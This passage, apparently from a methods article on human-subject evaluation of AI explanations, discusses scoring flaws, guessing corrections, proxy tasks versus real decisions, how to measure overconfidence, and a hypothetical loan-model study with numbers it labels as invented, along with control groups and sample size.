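Another weakness of the scoring is that Yadav and colleagues compared the distribution of workers' answers with the distribution of true values. Suppose the right answer was 4 for the network shown to half the workers and 9 for the network shown to the other half. If the first half all answered 9 and the second half all answered 4, the two distributions would match and the feature would get full marks, although every answer was wrong. Marking each answer separately avoids this.

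Yadav and colleagues then tested whether explanations built from these features helped. Workers chose two people from a network of 20, read why the algorithm's choice was better, and revised their own. When the explanation mentioned a single feature, 36% made a choice that met the stated condition, compared with 24% of people who had no explanation. When the explanation listed several features, only 4.6% did.

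The researchers concluded that the long explanations were completely uninterpretable. That may be too harsh, because a long explanation sets several conditions, and meeting all of them is harder. The figure for people without an explanation was about 24% in both comparisons, which suggests that the researchers did not require that group to meet the longer list of conditions.

### Some questions are easier to guess

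*With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* shows how much the results can depend on the type of question. Its 271 participants saw how five fictitious friends had rated ten restaurants and which one a system recommended. The system used one of three rules, such as choosing the restaurant with the highest total rating. Participants got no explanation, a sentence stating the rule, or the sentence and a chart. After six practice rounds, they answered two questions of each type:

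| Question | No explanation | Text | Text and chart | Possible answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict the recommendation | 73% | 81% | 74% | Four or more |
| Choose a change that would alter it | 52% | 54% | 53% | Four or more |
| Say whether a recommendation is correct | 82% | 91% | 84% | Two |

Scores were highest for spotting errors, but guessing would give 50% on those questions and at most 25% on the others. If *g* is the share that guessing would give, the corrected score is (share correct − *g*) / (1 − *g*). For people without an explanation, this gives (0.82 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.64 for spotting errors and, with four options, (0.73 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 0.64 for predicting the recommendation, so the two types of question were about equally hard. The counterfactual questions were harder, with a corrected score of 0.36. They also took nearly two minutes each, probably because people had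 to apply the rule several times.

The explanations made no significant difference to the scores, perhaps because even people without an explanation had watched the system make six recommendations and could work out the rule for themselves. Across all six questions, people who read the sentence averaged about 6 points more than people with no explanation. Given how much individual scores varied, the data are compatible with anything from a loss of about 1 point to a gain of about 14, so they don't show that explanations are useless.

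### Real tasks, simplified tasks and no people

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations into three levels according to how closely they resemble real use:

- **Application-grounded** evaluation tests the intended users on the real task, such as loan officers deciding on applications. Doshi-Velez and Kim suggest comparing the explanations with ones written by people.
- **Human-grounded** evaluation gives people a simpler task. Members of the public might predict a fictitious bank's scores. This is cheaper and makes it easier to recruit enough participants.
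- **Functionally grounded** evaluation uses no people. Software might count the features in an explanation or measure its fidelity.

Doshi-Velez and Kim consider the last of these most appropriate once studies with people have validated the measure. Baer and colleagues ran such a check on fidelity. They compared the group whose highlighting was fully accurate with three groups whose highlighting overlapped the right stretch of the curve by 85%, 70% or 55%. The groups correctly predicted 69%, 62%, 54% and 53% of the AI's classifications, respectively. Raising fidelity from 55% to 70% would be a large improvement on the measure, but Baer and colleagues could rule out that it improved users' predictions by 10 percentage points or more.

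Simplified tasks can mislead too. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (*Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, 2020) tested explanations from a simulated AI that judged whether a plate of food contained more than a certain percentage of fat. One type of explanation showed four similar plates, and the other listed the ingredients the AI had recognised. In one experiment, 183 people predicted what the AI would decide. In another, 102 people made the judgement themselves, 65 of them with the AI's advice and both types of explanation.

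| | Predicting the AI: plates | Predicting the AI: ingredients | Own decision: plates | Own decision: ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred this version | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Trusted this version more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Right when the AI made a mistake | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred explanations that showed similar plates, while people who made their own decisions preferred explanations that listed ingredients. But the ingredients made them worse at noticing the AI's mistakes, so a company that relied on preferences in the realistic task would have chosen the more dangerous explanation. The forward simulation test did not favour the ingredients, but it also did not reveal the most important difference, which was how well people noticed the AI's mistakes.

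Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people avoid mental effort when they can. Predicting the AI's answer forces them to study the explanation, whereas someone making a decision can take the AI's advice without studying it. The prediction task also had a flaw that the paper does not discuss. Participants saw the true fat content, and the AI was right 75% of the time, so someone who ignored the explanation and gave the true answer would have scored about 75%, which is higher than the participants' average of 64%.

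The researchers also watched 11 people make the real decisions while thinking aloud. Eight preferred the similar plates, as people in the prediction task had. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking made the participants think harder. Interviews and moderated sessions help researchers discover how people misread an explanation, but they may make people look more careful than they are at work.

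### Measuring overconfidence

Researchers can put perceived and tested understanding in the same unit by asking people, after each answer, how likely it is to be right. Overconfidence is then mean confidence minus the share of correct answers:

$$\text{overconfidence} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} c_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} x_i$$

Here n is the number of questions, c is the stated probability that an answer is right, and x is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Someone who is 80% confident on average and gets six out of ten right has an overconfidence of 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20. *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) recorded both confidence and correctness in a survey about mathematical formulas, but used confidence to weight the answers rather than to measure overconfidence.

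Measured overconfidence depends on how hard the questions are. A person who claims 75% confidence on everything will look overconfident on a hard test and underconfident on an easy one, so only scores on the same questions are comparable. An overall score can also hide errors that cancel out. If someone is 90% confident on questions they get half right, and 50% confident on an equal number they get 90% right, their overall overconfidence is zero. Researchers should therefore report overconfidence for each type of question.

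Researchers can also measure how people's self-ratings change after they explain the model or take a test, as in the five-stage re-rating procedure. Ratings also fell after the six questions in the restaurant study. A fall may only reflect modesty, so it is weaker evidence of false understanding than overconfidence is.

Self-ratings may also be least informative about the people who understand least. Baer and colleagues found that 40% and 37% of people in the two groups with the least accurate highlighting agreed that they understood how the AI worked, although both groups did little better than guessing on the test. Ratings rose with test scores mainly among people who had accurate highlighting and predicted well. The same concern applies to the Feature Understandability Scale, which relies on self-reports. The test Baer and colleagues used was also imperfect, since only 12 of the 23 people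 who got at least 80% right in the group with fully accurate highlighting could name the pattern the AI used.

### A study of columns, groups and groups that open

A study that tests whether abstraction causes false understanding has to change the form of the features and keep everything else the same. The bank's weighted sum is a convenient model for this. It has no interactions, so a group's total is exact, and nobody can blame a low score on an inaccurate explanation. The study would assign people at random to one of four versions:

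| Version | What it shows about applicant A |
|---|---|
| No explanation | Score of 0.50 |
| Separate columns | Score; income +0.25; debt −0.25; missed payments −0.10; region 0.00 |
| Named group | Score; financial stability 0.00; missed payments −0.10; region 0.00 |
| Group that opens | The same as the named group, with a button that reveals the formula and the values for income and debt |

Everyone would also see the applicants' incomes, debts, missed payments and regions. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues did the same with apartments, so that a difference between groups could not come from missing facts. The study would then have five steps:

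1. Participants study 12 applicants in their assigned version.
2. They rate how well they understand the model, from 1 to 7.
3. They answer 20 questions about new applicants, for whom they see only the records, and say how confident they are in each answer.
4. They explain in writing how the model uses income and debt, then rate their understanding again.
5. They see their marks.

Ten of the questions ask which of two applicants scores higher, or whether they score the same. The other ten ask about changes inside the group. If someone's income rises by 16,000 and their debt by 8,000, the score stays the same, because the first change adds 0.20 and the second subtracts 0.20. If both rise by 8,000, the score falls by 0.10. Each question has three possible answers, so guessing would give an accuracy of about 0.33.

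Participants don't see their marks until the end because feedback would teach them how to answer later questions and might lower their confidence. The written explanation comes after the test because it could make people think harder.

Suppose the results were as follows. All the numbers are invented.

| Version | Confidence | Share correct | Overconfidence | Correct: comparing applicants | Correct: changes inside the group |
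|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.07 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Separate columns | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Named group | 0.78 | 0.55 | 0.23 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| Group that opens | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.06 | 0.76 | 0.60 |

If the difference in overconfidence were too large to be chance, the named group would have created more false understanding on this test than separate columns did. People were more confident with the named group (0.78 against 0.66), but no more accurate (0.55 against 0.60). If readers of the named group were 0.78 confident on both types of question, the last two columns show that they judged their accuracy almost perfectly when comparing applicants, but were far too confident about changes inside the group.

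The mix of questions should reflect what the reader has to do, because it can change which presentation scores higher. The researchers chose to make half the questions about changes inside the group. If only a fifth had been about such changes, the named group would have scored 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.67, ahead of separate columns at 0.60. A loan officer who mostly ranks applicants might be better off with the named group, but an applicant deciding what to change would not.

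The results also would not show that the familiar name caused the overconfidence, because the named group is one line shorter than the separate columns, and a shorter list may look easier. To separate these explanations, researchers could add a version with the same total under a meaningless name, such as "factor 1". If people were just as overconfident with that version, the familiar name would not be the cause. Another version could use the label "financial stability (income and debt)" to test whether naming the contents is enough to prevent the overconfidence.

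If people do better with the feature group that opens, researchers would need to know how many people opened it. They could record the clicks, but they should still compare everyone who had the button with everyone who did not, because the people who click may be more curious and might do better anyway. "Financial stability" is also an unusually difficult group, because income and debt cancel out for some applicants. To draw a conclusion about abstraction in general, the study would need to include groups such as "participation", whose features usually push the prediction in the same direction.

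### Control groups and prior knowledge

Researchers need a control group that gets no explanation to tell whether any explanation helps. Without one, they can only compare explanations with each other. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) compared feature importance scores and two kinds of counterfactual with no explanation. Only counterfactuals that gave a range of values, instead of a single value, significantly improved understanding. Baer and colleagues had no such group, so they could not say whether their least accurate highlighting was useless or drew people's attention away from the right place.

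A control group also shows how much people can work out from what they already know. In the invented results, people without an explanation scored 0.45, which is better than guessing, because anyone would expect debt to count against an applicant. A test before the study could also measure this, but it would tell participants what to look for. Baer and colleagues avoided the problem by using abstract curves that nobody knew anything about, but this made the task less realistic.

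Some benefits may come simply from receiving something that looks like an explanation. A placebo explanation can test for this, such as a sentence saying that the model "analysed the applicant's data to reach a score". *Beyond Satisfaction* (Shymanski et al., 2025) compared placebo explanations with ones people could act on. If a placebo raises self-ratings as much as a real explanation does, the ratings are weak evidence of what people have learned.

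The order also matters when each person sees several versions. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) tested 25 people on a new type of model and an older one, but always asked about the new one first. The paper warns that this makes its comparison less reliable. Buçinca and colleagues varied the order, which prevents practice or tiredness from favouring one version.

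### How many people, and which ones

The number of participants depends on the size of the difference the researchers want to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two groups at the usual 5% threshold, each group needs about

$$n \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{d^2}$$

people, where σ is the standard deviation of individual scores. In the invented study, the difference in overconfidence between the named group and the separate columns was 0.17. If σ is 0.25, about 34 people per group would be enough. The difference in accuracy was only 0.05, and detecting that with a σ of 0.17 would take about 180 per group. A study with 50 per group could therefore establish that the named group made people more overconfident without establishing that it made them less accurate.

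Baer and colleagues planned for a standard deviation of 0.173 and recruited about 50 people per group. But scores in the fully accurate group had a standard deviation of 0.237, because some people understood the pattern and others were guessing. The difference of 6.6 points between that group and the next one was therefore inconclusive. To show that two versions are equally good, researchers need a different test, in which they decide in advance how large a difference would matter and then check whether the data rule it out. Baer and colleagues did this with a limit of 10 points.

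A large online sample can't replace the people who will use the explanation. Loan officers know how debt affects lending, and they may read "financial stability" differently from members of the public. The bank could give officers past applications whose outcomes it knows, including some where the model was wrong because the software had filled in a missing income. It could then measure how often officers caught the mistake with each version of the explanation. Including the model's mistakes matters because in Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, participants' accuracy differed between the explanations only when the AI was wrong.

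For rejected applicants, the real task is deciding what to do next. The bank could ask them what they would change before applying again, run the model with those changes, and see whether the score reaches the approval threshold. This tests whether applicants understand the model, but not whether the changes would make them more likely to repay the loan.
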